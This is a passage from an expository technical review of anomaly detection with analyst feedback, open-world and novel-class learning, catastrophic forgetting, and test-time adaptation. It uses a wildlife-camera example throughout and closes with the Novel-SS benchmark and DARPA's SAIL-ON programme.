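Rejected photographs usually go to a person, who also makes mistakes. If checking a photograph counts as 0.05 of an error and the reviewer mislabels 10% of photographs, c is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85. A reviewer who is good with foxes and poor with bats would need a different threshold for each animal.

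### Letting the analyst's answers change the ranking

A person's answer can also improve the detector. Many statistical outliers are of no interest to the analyst. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer's password file, which may look anomalous because programs access it differently from other files. A security analyst knows the reason and doesn't want to see the file flagged again.

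*Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) proposed a loop in which the detector shows an analyst its highest-scoring case, the analyst labels it "anomaly" or "nominal", and the detector adjusts its scores before choosing the next case. The loop stops after the analyst has labeled a set number of cases, usually fewer than 100. The aim is to show the analyst as many true anomalies as possible within that limit, whereas ordinary active learning selects the cases whose labels will most improve a classifier's accuracy on new data.

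The detector, LODA, projects the rows onto random directions, builds a histogram along each, and averages how surprising a row is across the histograms. Feedback turns this into a weighted average. The algorithm looks for weights, fairly close to equal, that put labelled anomalies in the top 3% of scores and labelled nominal rows below that cut-off. Histograms that depend on irrelevant columns tend to lose weight, so by labelling rows the analyst also selects columns.

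The method can learn even if every answer so far has been "nominal". Dietterich describes a similar system, DEMUD, for rock spectra from a NASA Mars rover. DEMUD fits principal components only to the spectra the user has called uninteresting, then shows the user the spectrum that these components reconstruct worst.

*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applied active anomaly discovery to isolation forest by giving every node of every tree its own weight. Siddiqui and colleagues then found a much simpler update, which starts with a weight of 1 on every edge, the link from one node of a tree to the next. A row's anomaly score is minus the sum of the weights along its paths through all the trees, so at first the rows with the shortest paths score highest, as in standard isolation forest. In the simplest version, labelling a row "nominal"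 adds 1 to the weight of every edge on its paths, and labelling it "anomaly" subtracts 1, with zero as the minimum weight.

Suppose the row at the top of the biologist's list records a routine battery change on Monday. It passes through 300 edges in total. Two other rows share some of those edges:

| Row | Edges on its paths | Edges shared with Monday's row | Score before | Score after "nominal" | Score after "anomaly" |
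|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery change on Friday | 320 | 200 | −320 | −520 | −120 |
| Failing thermometer | 350 | 80 | −350 | −430 | −270 |

Without feedback, she would see Friday's battery change next. After she answers "nominal", the shared edges count double, and the failing thermometer moves ahead of the battery change. If she were looking for battery changes and answered "anomaly", Friday's row would stay ahead.

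### How many more anomalies feedback finds

Das and colleagues tested the isolation forest version on eight public tables, with a budget of 60 cases for the smaller tables and 100 for the larger ones. It sometimes found twice as many true anomalies as the ordinary forest and never did worse. Siddiqui and colleagues' method also found more than twice as many in some tests. On harder benchmarks with 1% anomalies, feedback usually helped, but on one group the simple update found slightly fewer anomalies than no feedback.

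They also used logs from three computers that a red team, testers who play the part of attackers, had broken into. These are the average numbers of cases an analyst had to review before reaching the first malicious file, process or connection:

| Computer | Items in the logs | Malicious items | Reviews without feedback | Reviews with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
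| 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 | 21.0 |

The figures without feedback for the first two computers are uncertain by about 25 reviews either way. Most of the malicious items remained undiscovered after 500 reviews, because many behaved like ordinary ones. One early find is still valuable, since investigators can trace the rest of the attack from it.

In all these experiments, a program stood in for the analyst by looking up the true label. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, 2019) instead used two supernova experts who had not helped develop the method. The experts examined the 40 highest-ranked of 1,999 objects, and with their feedback the method found about 80% more true anomalies than an ordinary isolation forest. This probably overstates the usual gain, because Ishida and colleagues tried several numerical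 descriptions of the objects and reported the one for which feedback helped most.

### The reviewer's time and disagreements

Even with feedback, most reviews can be fruitless. In a later SNAD search of 26.5 million light curves (records of brightness over time), experts inspected 2,100 outliers and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, 57 of them previously unreported. That is about 20 inspections per find, or an hour and 40 minutes of an expert's time if each inspection takes five minutes. AUROC doesn't measure this effort, because it is calculated over the whole ranking, including cases that nobody will have time to review.

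Known examples can save some of that time. *SNAD* describes a search for superluminous supernovae, which are rare and very bright. The search started with eight confirmed examples and used PineForest, which grows extra random trees after each expert answer and discards those that least match the expert's answers. Experts examined 120 candidates from about 14 million objects and found eight likely superluminous supernovae, two of them new. *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026) reports that as few as ten known examples can speed up PineForest considerably.

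The choice of algorithm also affects how many labels a system needs to find anomalies. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) gave three systems 100 labels each on a set of light curves. Protege found anomalies fastest for most of the run, followed by PineForest, with Astronomaly far behind. More labels don't always help. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) tested budgets of 30, 50 and 100 queries on time series, and one detector had its best F1 score with 50 queries on three of four datasets.

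Das and colleagues assumed that the analyst always answers correctly, but experts are sometimes unsure. PineForest lets them answer "unknown", which removes the object from the dataset without affecting the model. Experts also disagree about what is interesting. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) describes a system that collects answers through a public bot on the messaging service Telegram. Of the classes with enough answers, eclipsing binaries (pairs of stars that periodically block each other's light) were the only one that all the experts consistently called nominal. The team plans a separate model for each expert, because pooled answers could lower the ranking of an object that one specialist wants to see.

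### What high-scoring cases leave out

If a detector shows a person only its top-ranked cases, it gets no labels for the anomalies it ranks low. Readings from the biologist's thermometer that is stuck at an ordinary 12 degrees may never reach the top of the list, so she can't label them as faults. Her labels are also a biased sample of the data. If 30 of the 100 cases she reviews are faults, she can't conclude that 30% of all rows are faulty, or that she has seen every kind of fault.

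Feedback can make the selection narrower still. Das and colleagues plotted the cases their algorithm chose and saw it concentrate on regions where the analyst had already confirmed anomalies. This is efficient when anomalies come in clusters, but the analyst may use the whole review budget on one kind of fraud. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), which concerns auditors reviewing company accounts, raises this problem and says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has measured whether feedback helps reviewers find more types of anomaly or only more cases of the types they have already found.

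*Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) proposes choosing more varied cases. In one illustration, the algorithm takes the 15 highest-scoring rows and finds a small set of compact boxes from the trees that covers them all. It then picks five rows whose boxes overlap as little as possible. An analyst might then see one battery change and four other problems instead of five similar battery changes. All 15 rows still come from the top of the ranking, so the analyst still wouldn't see the stuck thermometer.

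To find it, the biologist would have to check rows at random, whatever their scores. If 1% of rows are faulty, she would need to check 100 on average to find one. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find anomalies, but they can give an unbiased estimate of how many the detector is missing.

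## Learning new classes and adapting to new conditions

Suppose the biologist's reviews show that raccoon dogs now visit her cameras regularly and that many autumn photographs are foggy. She wants the classifier to name the animals in both cases. The arrival of raccoon dogs is a semantic shift, so the classifier has to distinguish them from foxes. Fog is a covariate shift, and the classifier has to ignore its effects and label a deer the same way in fog as in clear weather.

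An anomaly score alone doesn't show whether an unfamiliar input belongs to a known class or a new one. Suppose a network describes each photograph by two features, with the average deer at (10, 0) and the average fox at (0, 10). A foggy deer at (7, 0) and a raccoon dog at (3, 10) both lie 3 units from the nearest average, so a score based on that distance is the same for both. Merging each with its nearest class would label raccoon dogs as foxes, while making each a new class would treat foggy deer as a separate species.

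A collection of photographs provides more evidence than a single one for telling a new species from a new condition such as fog. Fog tends to change every species' photographs in a similar way, so methods for adapting to new conditions look for a shared change. A new species adds a cluster of photographs and leaves the other clusters where they were, so methods for learning new classes look for new clusters.

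### Adding classes that a person has labelled

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, describe a system that repeats three steps:

1. Label images of known classes and mark the rest as unknown.
2. Collect the unknown images and find out which new classes they contain.
3. Add those classes to the classifier without retraining it from scratch.

They would like to automate the second step but assume that people do the labelling.

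The starting point is the nearest class mean classifier, which stores the average feature vector of each class and gives an image the label of the closest average. Adding a class only requires storing one more average. However, the classifier assigns every image to a known class, and converting the distances to probabilities with softmax doesn't fix this. For example, an image at (30, 0) is 20 units from the average deer and about 32 from the average fox, but a softmax over the negative squared distances gives deer a probability of almost 1.

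Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), Bendale and Boult's method, instead gives class i a score proportional to

1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ / τ

where μᵢ is the class average and W is a linear map learned from the initial classes. The score is positive only within a distance τ of the average, and NNO marks an image as unknown if no class has a positive score. With τ = 2.5 and no change from W, it rejects the image at (30, 0), the raccoon dog and the foggy deer, and a person has to sort them.

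Bendale and Boult tested NNO on ImageNet, learning W from 50 or 200 categories and then adding others. With 500 known and 500 unknown categories, they report an improvement of almost 74% over the nearest class mean classifier. That classifier mislabels every unknown image, so it was bound to do badly. In a smaller test, they added a threshold on its softmax probability, and it still did much worse than NNO.

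Learning W for 50 categories took 15 hours, while adding a category only required averaging its features. But W stays fixed, so NNO can't learn a new feature to separate a new species from an old one. The experiment also took its new categories from ImageNet's labelled training data, so it didn't test what happens when the detector has to collect the examples itself and misses some. *Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019) extends the approach to robots and uses images from the web to reduce the need for human help.

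### Discovering classes by clustering

The biologist would save time if a program sorted the unlabelled photographs into likely species before she looked at them. Novel class discovery does this using what a network learned from labelled images of other classes, but it assumes that all the unlabelled images come from new classes. Her photographs don't fit that assumption because they mix foxes and raccoon dogs. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) allows unlabelled images from both known and new classes.

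In their tests, half of the images from some classes have labels. For CIFAR-10, this means 12,500 labelled images from five classes and 37,500 unlabelled images from all ten. The method works as follows:

1. Take a transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and fine-tune its last block. Training pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes other images away. It also pulls together labelled images of the same class.
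2. Place one cluster centre at the average of each labelled class, and choose starting centres for the new classes from the unlabelled images.
3. Assign each unlabelled image to the nearest centre. Labelled images always stay in the cluster of their own class.
4. Recompute the centres and repeat the assignment until it settles.

The third step needs the total number of clusters, k. To estimate it, Vaze and colleagues run ordinary k-means, which ignores the labels, on the whole collection with different values of k. They keep the k whose clusters best match the classes of the labelled images. The match is worse when k is too low, which merges foxes with badgers, or too high, which splits the foxes into several clusters.

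This assumes that the new classes are about as finely divided as the labelled ones. Vaze and colleagues point out that the same car photographs could be sorted by manufacturer, model or variant, and argue that only the labels can show which grouping is intended. If the biologist has labelled species, the method should look for species rather than families.

Clusters have no names, so scoring them requires a matching step. The Hungarian algorithm pairs clusters with true classes in the way that makes the most images correct:

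accuracy = max over pairings p of (1/M) Σ 1{yᵢ = p(ŷᵢ)}

Here M is the number of unlabelled images, yᵢ is an image's true class, ŷᵢ is its cluster, and 1{…} is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose one cluster contains 40 foxes and 10 raccoon dogs, another 5 foxes and 25 raccoon dogs, and a third 20 badgers. The best pairing of clusters with classes gets 40 + 25 + 20 = 85 of the 100 images right, an accuracy of 85%.

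Vaze and colleagues obtained these results, with accuracies in per cent. They supplied the true number of classes when measuring accuracy.

| Data | Labelled classes | All classes | Estimated number | Accuracy, known classes | Accuracy, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 97.9 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 76.2 | 66.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 100 | 200 | 231 | 56.6 | 48.7 |
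| Herbarium19 (plants) | 341 | 683 | 520 | 51.0 | 27.0 |

The method worked well on everyday objects but much less well on similar species, which interest biologists most. It still clearly improved on methods adapted from novel class discovery. In 2022, one of these, UNO+, reached 80.6% on the known classes of CIFAR-100 but only 47.2% on the new ones, because its final classification layer had overfitted to the labelled classes. *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) instead estimates the number of classes during training, by splitting clusters that separate easily and merging those that overlap.

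### Catastrophic forgetting

If the network's features don't distinguish raccoon dogs from foxes, the biologist has to change the network itself. Training it only on the new photographs can destroy its ability to recognize the old species. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because training overwrites weights that recognizing the old species depended on. Retraining on old and new photographs together avoids it, but requires keeping all the old data and repeating the training for every new class.

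Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, protects the important weights instead. When training on a new task B after an old task A, it minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the second derivative of the old loss near a minimum. It measures how quickly performance on the old task worsens when weight i changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

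The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. After the old task, the distribution p(θ | old data) contains all the information the old data provide about good weights, and it serves as the prior for the new task. This distribution is too complicated to compute, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ* with precisions Fᵢ. The negative logarithm of this Gaussian is the penalty.

Suppose a network has two weights, both 0 after the old task, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. The new task's loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², so any two weights that add up to 2 solve it. With λ = 1, three ways of training give:

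| Training | θ₁ | θ₂ | Loss on new task | Increase in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Same stiffness (5.05) for both weights | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Elastic weight consolidation learns a new task mostly by changing weights that were unimportant for the old task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally makes the network worse at both tasks.

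Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty prevented it from learning new ones properly, while elastic weight consolidation let it do well on both. In a harder test, an agent played ten Atari games in turn. It learned several of them with elastic weight consolidation, but never more than one without it. Replaying recent experience and reserving a few weights for each game also helped protect the agent from forgetting.

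*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) replicates an earlier paper of the same title. In tests on shuffled and rotated digits, it confirmed that the original paper's method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the method promising but says it is still unclear how widely it applies.

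The shuffled tasks in these tests all used the same ten digits, but the biologist needs a new output for "raccoon dog". The weights leading to that output did not exist during the old task, so the penalty doesn't limit how they change. If she trained only on raccoon dogs, the network could reduce its loss by labelling every animal "raccoon dog", so she would still need to include some old fox photographs.

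### Adapting when only some classes are shared

Fog changes how a deer looks but not which class it belongs to. Domain adaptation addresses such changes in appearance using labelled images from one setting, the source, and unlabelled images from another, the target. Older methods assumed that both settings contain the same classes. Panareda Busto and Gall dropped this assumption in 2017 and called the new problem open-set domain adaptation. The source and target share the classes of interest, but each may also contain others.

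Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition*, give an extended version of the method, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each target image either to a source class, at a cost equal to its squared distance from the class average, or to no class, at a fixed cost λ. Choose the assignments with the lowest total cost, subject to every class receiving at least one image.
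2. Find the linear map W that brings the source averages S_c closest to the target images T_t assigned to them, by minimising ½ Σ ‖W S_c − T_t‖². Move all the source images with this map.

The process usually settles after three to five rounds. A classifier trained on the moved source images then labels the whole target set, including its unknown images.

In the two-feature example, suppose λ is 30 and an otter, which is not one of the known species, has features (1, 1). The foggy deer at (7, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from the deer average, which is below λ, so the method assigns it to that class. The otter's squared distance from either class average is 82, so it stays unassigned and doesn't affect the map. If foggy foxes lie at (0, 7), the map shrinks both averages by 30% to match the foggy images.

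But the raccoon dog at (3, 10) also has a cost of only 9, so the method would treat it as a fox and let it distort the map. Leaving out distant images protects the adaptation from unknown classes that look very different from the known ones, but not from those that look similar.

### Adapting during use

Domain adaptation needs the source images and a collection of target images. A camera in the field may have neither, so test-time adaptation updates the network on unlabelled images as they arrive. The best-known method, Tent (2021), adjusts only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which standardise its activations. It chooses the adjustments to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

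H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and zero when the network is certain.

Making a network more confident makes sense for fog. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains that many changes in conditions lower a network's confidence without changing its predicted class, so raising its confidence tends to restore its old behaviour. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that, when all the images showed known classes, Tent brought the largest average benefit of three methods and helped most under the worst conditions.

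Unknown classes turn this strength into a weakness. Suppose a foggy deer and a raccoon dog both get probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the known classes, and "deer" has the highest probability for the foggy deer:

| Update | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy | Anomaly score (1 − top probability) | Effect on foggy deer | Effect on raccoon dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.60 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
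| Minimise entropy | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.20 | Correct and confident | Looks familiar |
| Maximise entropy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 | Loses its label | Looks unfamiliar |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, minimising entropy switches off the alarm for the raccoon dog. Maximising entropy keeps the alarm on but prevents the network from recognising the deer. Because the two inputs have the same probabilities, no rule based on those probabilities alone can choose the right update for both.

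The damage also spreads to other images, because every update changes the whole network. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) write the largest logit as ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ, where h is the feature vector, w contains the weights of the predicted class, and θ is the angle between them. Test-time adaptation leaves w fixed, so the network gains confidence mostly by lengthening h. They found that feature vectors grew longer for both known and unknown inputs. Detectors recognise unknown classes partly by their short feature vectors, so this makes detection harder.

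### Filtering or separating unknown inputs

Several methods try to keep unknown images from causing this damage, some by leaving suspicious images out of the update. SoTTA learns only from images with confident predictions. According to *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025), OSTTA leaves out images on which the adapted network is less confident than the original one. SAR leaves out images with high entropy or unstable gradients, although it was not designed for unknown classes. UniEnt instead separates the images into two groups, minimising entropy for those presumed known and maximising it for those presumed unknown.

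Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, compared these methods independently. Half of the images came from CIFAR-10 and half were house numbers, with the same severe corruptions, such as noise, applied to both. They reset the network before each of the 15 kinds of corruption. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a similar test without resets. These are the accuracies on known classes and the AUROCs for detecting house numbers, in per cent:

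| Method | Accuracy, with resets | AUROC, with resets | Accuracy, no resets | AUROC, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 | not tested | not tested |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 | 72.7 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 92.2 |
| ROSETTA | not tested | not tested | 84.9 | 85.1 |
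| UAPA | not tested | not tested | 84.5 | 96.2 |

With resets, Tent made the network better at labelling but worse at detection, as expected from the example. Without resets, the network did worse at both than it did with no adaptation. SoTTA had the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC, probably because the network made confident predictions for some house numbers, which then passed SoTTA's filter.

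Despite its high AUROC, UniEnt loses accuracy on known images when it rejects unfamiliar ones. At the threshold that gave the best average of the two tasks, it rejected 89.5% of the house numbers but accepted and correctly labelled only 65.2% of the known images, compared with 84.7% when it accepted everything. Li and Shelhamer also tried replacing softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that all the probabilities can be low. This raised Tent's AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% and left its accuracy almost unchanged at 85.1%.

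When the network separates images wrongly, it applies the opposite of the right update to them. Zhao and colleagues measured how often common scores separate images correctly, using the true answers to choose the best threshold. Entropy was correct for 76% of images in the CIFAR-10 test and 60% in a harder test built from Tiny ImageNet.

ROSETTA, a method by Zhao and colleagues, adjusts each image's feature vector instead of maximising entropy. If the image is presumed known, ROSETTA turns the vector towards the average of its class, which raises confidence without lengthening the vector. If the image is presumed unknown, ROSETTA shortens the vector. They report that ROSETTA outperforms earlier methods on both tasks, but its AUROC was lower than UniEnt's in the test by Hu and colleagues.

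UAPA, the method of Hu and colleagues, sorts images by the angle between their features in an unadapted copy of the network and the weights of the nearest class, and by the uncertainty in the adapted network's logits. It then combines UniEnt's two entropy updates with an extra loss that pulls presumed known images towards class averages and pushes presumed unknown ones away. The new sorting rule seems to matter less than the rest of the method. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with UniEnt's rule, the average AUROC on two CIFAR tests fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%, while UniEnt itself scored 90.1%.

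### Similar classes, long streams and one-sided batches

House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. When Hu and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the CIFAR classes as unknown, UAPA's AUROC fell to 64.3%, and no other method exceeded 63%. With a transformer on the Tiny ImageNet test, UAPA's AUROC was only 52.9%, close to chance, and it labelled 28.5% of known images correctly.

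Errors can also build up over time. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) tested a filter that relies on the adapting network's own entropy. The filter sorted images well for about 300 batches before accumulated mistakes sharply reduced its accuracy. The original, unadapted network is a poor substitute because it has low confidence even in many images from known classes under the new conditions. A running average of the adapting network's weights worked better because it changes more slowly but still adapts to the new conditions.

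Entropy minimisation can fail even without unknown classes. Fog may make two known species hard to tell apart before adaptation starts, and *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) shows that the updates then reinforce the wrong grouping. In the extreme case, a network that labels every image "fox" with certainty has an entropy of zero. Several methods in the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) are designed to prevent such collapse.

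A common precaution, which ROSETTA also uses, is to encourage varied predictions by subtracting the entropy of the batch's *average* prediction from the loss. If a network labels one image "fox" and another "badger" with certainty, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and its entropy is 0.69, whereas the entropy is 0 if it labels both "fox" with certainty.

This reward relies on every batch containing a mixture of classes. A camera beside a badger sett may photograph only badgers, and the reward would then push the network to label some of them as foxes. Hu and colleagues tested batches that each contained a single class, using the transformer on the Tiny ImageNet test. UAPA had the highest accuracy, at 23.3%, but this was only slightly above the 22.1% of the network without adaptation. Its AUROC was 52.7%.

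## Systems that detect, identify and adapt

Some methods are designed to adapt to new conditions, such as fog, and others to learn new classes, such as a new species. The biologist's cameras will encounter both kinds of change, and others, without anyone telling the system which has occurred. Tematelewo's thesis includes a benchmark for this situation, Novel-SS, and a baseline system, DCA-SS, where DCA stands for "detect, characterize and accommodate".

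### The Novel-SS benchmark

Novel-SS contains 163,560 images from Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of over seven million photographs from 225 camera traps in Tanzania. An ordinary image shows one of ten known species in daylight, with every animal standing or every animal moving. A novel image departs from this in one of five ways:

- **New species:** at least one animal of another kind, such as a baboon or a cheetah.
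- **New combination of species:** two or more known species together, such as zebras among wildebeest.
- **New activity:** an animal that is eating or resting.
- **New combination of activities:** some animals standing and others moving.
- **New environment:** night, dawn or dusk, fog, or snow. The fog and snow are computer effects added to ordinary images.

For each image, the system must report which species and activities are present and how many animals of each species there are. An existing detector, MegaDetector, has already drawn a box around each animal. Testing has four phases:

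1. The system trains on 120,343 ordinary images. It also receives a small validation set with examples of some novelties.
2. It processes 500 more ordinary images.
3. It processes 1,500 images in batches of ten, and an unknown share of them are novel. After each batch it can request the correct labels for some of the images. In the experiments the limit was half of each batch, or 750 labels in all.
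4. It processes 1,000 test images without any further labels or learning.

There are nine separate trials, one without novelty and eight with one kind of novelty each, counting each of the four environments as its own kind. The system isn't told which trial it is in or when the third phase begins. It should do well on the test images while requesting as few labels as possible, since each label takes a person's time.

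### Three signals and a type of novelty

DCA-SS uses a transformer with two sets of outputs, one for species and one for activities. It computes three kinds of novelty signal from this network. The first is the maximum logit for each animal, averaged over the animals in the image. The second averages each class's logit over the animals and then takes the maximum. These examples use only the logits for zebra and wildebeest:

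| Image | First animal | Second animal | Average of maxima | Maximum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two zebras | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Zebra and wildebeest | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 10 | 5 |
| Two baboons | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 | 3 |

The first signal separates the baboons from the known species, and the second also reveals the mixed pair. The third, meant for new environments, estimates how unusual the image's activations are in an early layer of the network, which responds to low-level features such as light and texture.

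A logistic regression converts the signals into six probabilities, one for "no novelty" and one for each kind of novelty. Tematelewo trained it on ordinary images and the novel examples in the validation set. This step automatically characterizes any novelty and changes how DCA-SS interprets the image.

Suppose the network gives one animal a 60% probability of being a zebra and 40% of being a wildebeest, and gives another animal 30% and 70%. If the image has no novelty, both animals must belong to the same species. The probability that both are zebras is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the probability that both are wildebeest is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so two wildebeest are more likely, at 61% after rescaling. If the image shows a new combination of species, the first animal is most likely a zebra and the second a wildebeest, at 78%. DCA-SS computes an answer for every type of novelty and weights it by that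 type's probability.

### The alarm, the labels and the update

DCA-SS compares the novelty scores of the first 300 images with those of the latest 40 to avoid requesting labels before anything has changed. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 80% of the early images and 50% of the latest ones score below some value, the gap is at least 0.3. A gap that large would arise by chance in well under 1% of single comparisons, but DCA-SS repeats the comparison throughout a trial, which makes a false alarm more likely. Tematelewo therefore simulated 1,000 trials without novelty and set the threshold so that 10% of them raised an alarm.

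After an alarm, DCA-SS requests labels for the five images in each batch with the highest novelty scores. Each label describes the whole image, without identifying which animal is which. If the label is "one zebra, one wildebeest", the system adds up the probabilities of every assignment of species to animals that fits the label. For the two animals above, that is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the system is trained to raise this total.

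DCA-SS updates the network with elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered for the old task. Updating after every batch would have taken too much computation, so DCA-SS updates the network once, at the end of the third phase.

### What each stage lost

Tematelewo compared DCA-SS with the same network without novelty handling. In the table, AUROC measures success at separating novel from ordinary images, and F1 measures success at recognising the species in the novel test images, or the activities in the two activity trials.

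| Trial | AUROC | Labels requested | F1, ordinary network | F1, DCA-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty | – | 570 | – | – |
| New species | 0.83 | 720 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| New combination of species | 0.96 | 735 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| New activity | 0.71 | 735 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| New combination of activities | 0.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.84 | 735 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Night | 1.00 | 740 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
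| Snow | 0.74 | 735 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 745 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

With new species, most of the loss came after detection. Judging from the 720 requests, the alarm came about 60 images into the third phase, and an AUROC of 0.83 is high enough to direct many of the requests to novel images. Yet F1 rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. Tematelewo attributes this to the system failing completely to recognise the rare new species. F1 is averaged over species, so failing on a rare species lowers the score as much as failing on a common one. Neither giving rare species more weight in training nor retraining the whole network on the old and new images together solved the problem.

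The night trial shows the same weakness more clearly. Detection was perfect, but the update raised F1 by only 0.03.

DCA-SS gained most on new combinations of species, where the average error in counting animals on novel images also fell from 7.64 to 2.45. The network could already recognize these species, so the main change needed was to drop the assumption that all the animals in an image belong to one species. Characterization makes this possible without learning any new features.

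In the fog trial, DCA-SS barely distinguished foggy images from clear ones, but this did little harm because the ordinary network already had an F1 of 0.77. The early alarm was probably luck because, judging by the 745 requests, it came after the first batch of ten, which is very little evidence when the score is so weak.

The alarm failed twice. One failure was in the trial without novelty, where it went off by mistake and used 570 labels. F1 for activities fell from 0.95 to 0.88 in that trial, probably because the system adapted unnecessarily. There was only one trial of this kind, so the false alarm could be one of the 10% that the threshold allows.

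In the trial with new combinations of activities, the system raised no alarm. The AUROC of 0.00 may mean that the system never started checking for novel images. Taken literally, it would mean that every novel image scored lower than every ordinary one, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test normally detects shifts in either direction and should have detected a difference that large. When Tematelewo supplied a perfect alarm, F1 on the novel images rose from 0.70 to 0.74.

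Each trial in the benchmark contains only one kind of novelty, and none uses a camera in a new location. The validation set includes examples of fog, snow, and dawn or dusk, so three of the four "new" environments were not entirely new, although Tematelewo saw no sign that this helped. Because MegaDetector supplies the boxes, the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find an unfamiliar kind of animal.

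### Novelty in games and simulators

A wildlife classifier can only refer an unfamiliar image to a person, but an agent that controls a vehicle or plays a game can also act and observe what happens. The agent receives constant feedback, but a wrong action can end the game or damage the vehicle.

From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded research on such agents through its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams designed agents, while six other teams designed the tests and kept the novelties secret. The programme separated the two groups because researchers who test their own agents know what changes to expect and may build in a response. It also required every agent to work in several domains.

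The programme distinguished eight kinds of novelty, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| Kind of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses new openings |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece removes the capturing player's piece |
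| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

In the tests, an agent first played under the normal rules, which then changed without warning. In Monopoly, the change was extra dice or shuffled squares. Other tests used Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game Doom and CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Perceptual tasks, such as image recognition, followed the same pattern.

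Two measures compare the agent with a good baseline that doesn't try to handle novelty. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The agent's novelty reaction performance is 60/80 = 0.75, which measures how much of normal performance it kept or recovered. Its performance task improvement is 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline.

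### Two theories of novelty

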